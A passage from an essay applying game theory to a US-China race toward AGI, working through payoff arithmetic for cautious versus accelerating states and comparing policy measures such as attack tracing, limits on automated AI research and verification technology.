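(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose reaching AGI first is worth *A* = 150 to a country and coming second is worth *B* = 90. A cautious country has a chance of *x* = 0.2 of still winning against one that speeds up, and if either speeds up, both suffer a harm of *c* = 25. Speeding up against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, which is worth 18. That is less than the harm of 25, so two countries that trust each other can both be cautious. They could also both speed up, if each expects the other to.

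Greed and fear can have the same effect in the formula. If greed raises *A* to 190, or fear of the winner lowers *B* to 50, the left side becomes 30 and both countries speed up. In either case, a believable promise to share benefits with the loser and leave it safe could raise *B* by 40 and bring the left side back to 18. But this would work on a greedy state only if it wanted wealth that others could share, since such a promise wouldn't satisfy a demand for territory.

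The model gives both countries the same payoffs and assumes that each knows them, so it leaves out the uncertainty about motives that concerned Glaser and Kydd. It is mainly useful for showing which assumptions the advice depends on. RAND's later model, by Philip Root, begins with payoffs that lead both countries to sabotage each other. When Root adds growing risks of misuse, spread and loss of control, cooperation becomes possible. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. That is probably right for two security seekers that fear a shared disaster and can check on each other, but it is much less certain if one state badly wants what victory would bring.

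### Policies that do tolerably well against both types

Several of these authors support similar measures despite their disagreements.

| Measure | Against a security seeker | Against a greedy state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that recover quickly from attack | Poses little danger to it | Makes an attack less useful | May look like preparation for a bid for dominance |
| Better tracing of cyberattacks | Reduces false accusations | Makes secret attacks riskier | Can't settle every case |
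| A limit on fully automated AI research, binding both sides | Lets it stop without falling behind | Penalizes the most dangerous route | It may cheat |
| Benefits that depend on good behavior | Make second place less frightening | Give it something to lose | May make it stronger |
| Technology for checking agreements | Lets it trust a mutual limit | Makes cheating easier to catch | May expose secrets |

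Better tracing of attacks is probably the easiest measure to justify, since a state loses little by having it, whichever type of rival it faces. The limit on automated research could do more good but would be harder to arrange. It should come with a threat if the rival breaks it and assurance if the rival complies, a combination that would also suit a rival that is both greedy and insecure.

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more ambitious combination. In its scenario, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research, and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction," in which each could destroy the others' computing power. A security seeker could see that nobody was secretly ahead, and a greedy state would risk losing its computers if it broke the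 agreement. But governments would have to give up secrecy and protection from attack, so a greedy state that hid some computing power could gain a great deal.

Other proposals put off the choice. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six broad strategies and identifies "no-regret" steps that could serve as a foundation. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a RAND plan called "Freedom of Action," under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open. The plan includes crisis plans and tools to verify possible agreements, which would be useful whatever China wants. It also aims to secure American geopolitical advantage, which a frightened Chinese government could see as a threat.

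Keeping options open has a drawback if an agreement becomes harder to reach as AGI approaches. Abraham and colleagues examine this with a version of their model in which countries invest repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI. In the greedy and fearful examples above, speeding up yields 5 more than caution (30 − 25) in the period when AGI arrives. Caution can still be the better choice if it yields enough extra in the periods before then. If the chance of AGI arriving in each period is 10%, caution has to yield only about 0.6 more per earlier period. At 50%, it has to yield 5 more. So if a government waits until it is sure of its rival's motives, an agreement that both sides would once have kept may no longer hold.
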